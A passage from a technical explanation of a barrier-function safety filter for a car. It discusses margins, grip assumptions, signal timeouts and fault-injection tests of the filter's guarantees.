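Inside the verified envelope, changing the settings must not break the original guarantee. Varying γ does not break it, as with the confidence-adjusted filter. If the filter subtracts a margin m from h, the barrier condition becomes

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ)·h(now) + γ·m(now) + [m(next) − m(now)].

The car stays in the original certified set if m is never negative and the filter can always satisfy this condition. But a sudden increase in m may require h to rise, which a car cannot achieve by braking in a straight line. The filter then has to apply the fallback controller while h is still positive, instead of returning an error.

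Changing the assumed grip is different because it changes h itself. At 20 m/s with 25 m of clear road, a car is inside the set computed for a grip of 1.05 but outside the set for 0.6, which requires 34 m. The engineer can test these transitions inside the envelope by switching the signal between its extremes at every step. As long as the test never assumes more grip than the road has, a single crash would mean that the proof or the software has a fault.

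The formula also shows why the filter should shrink its margin slowly. Reducing m by 1 cm in a 0.02 s step lets the car use up h 0.5 m/s faster. If the margin can shrink by at most 0.5 m/s, a false all-clear lasting 0.4 s removes at most 0.2 m of it. Without a limit, the filter could remove the whole margin at once. The limit should not apply when the margin grows, because that would delay the response to a real warning.

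If the signal is missing or too old, the filter should return to its conservative setting. At 20 m/s, the car travels 2 m during a 0.1 s timeout, and the conservative setting helps only if the car still has enough room to meet it. Engineers should test this by cutting the signal while the car is driving as fast as the permissive setting allows, then checking whether it can still avoid failure under the conservative assumptions. If it can't, the permissive setting needs a lower speed limit.

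A signal that is wrong but looks valid is harder to handle because it doesn't trigger the timeout. To test this, the engineer can hold the grip estimate at 1.0 on ice, or shift the estimated position by half a metre while reporting almost no position uncertainty. The filter then behaves as it would at its most permissive setting, so the engineer needs to know how often that setting fails in the same conditions. A minimum margin that no signal can remove limits the damage.

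The engineer should also delay a correct signal by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 s to find the longest delay the car tolerates. In the ice example, the car crashes even with no delay, so a faster update rule would not help.
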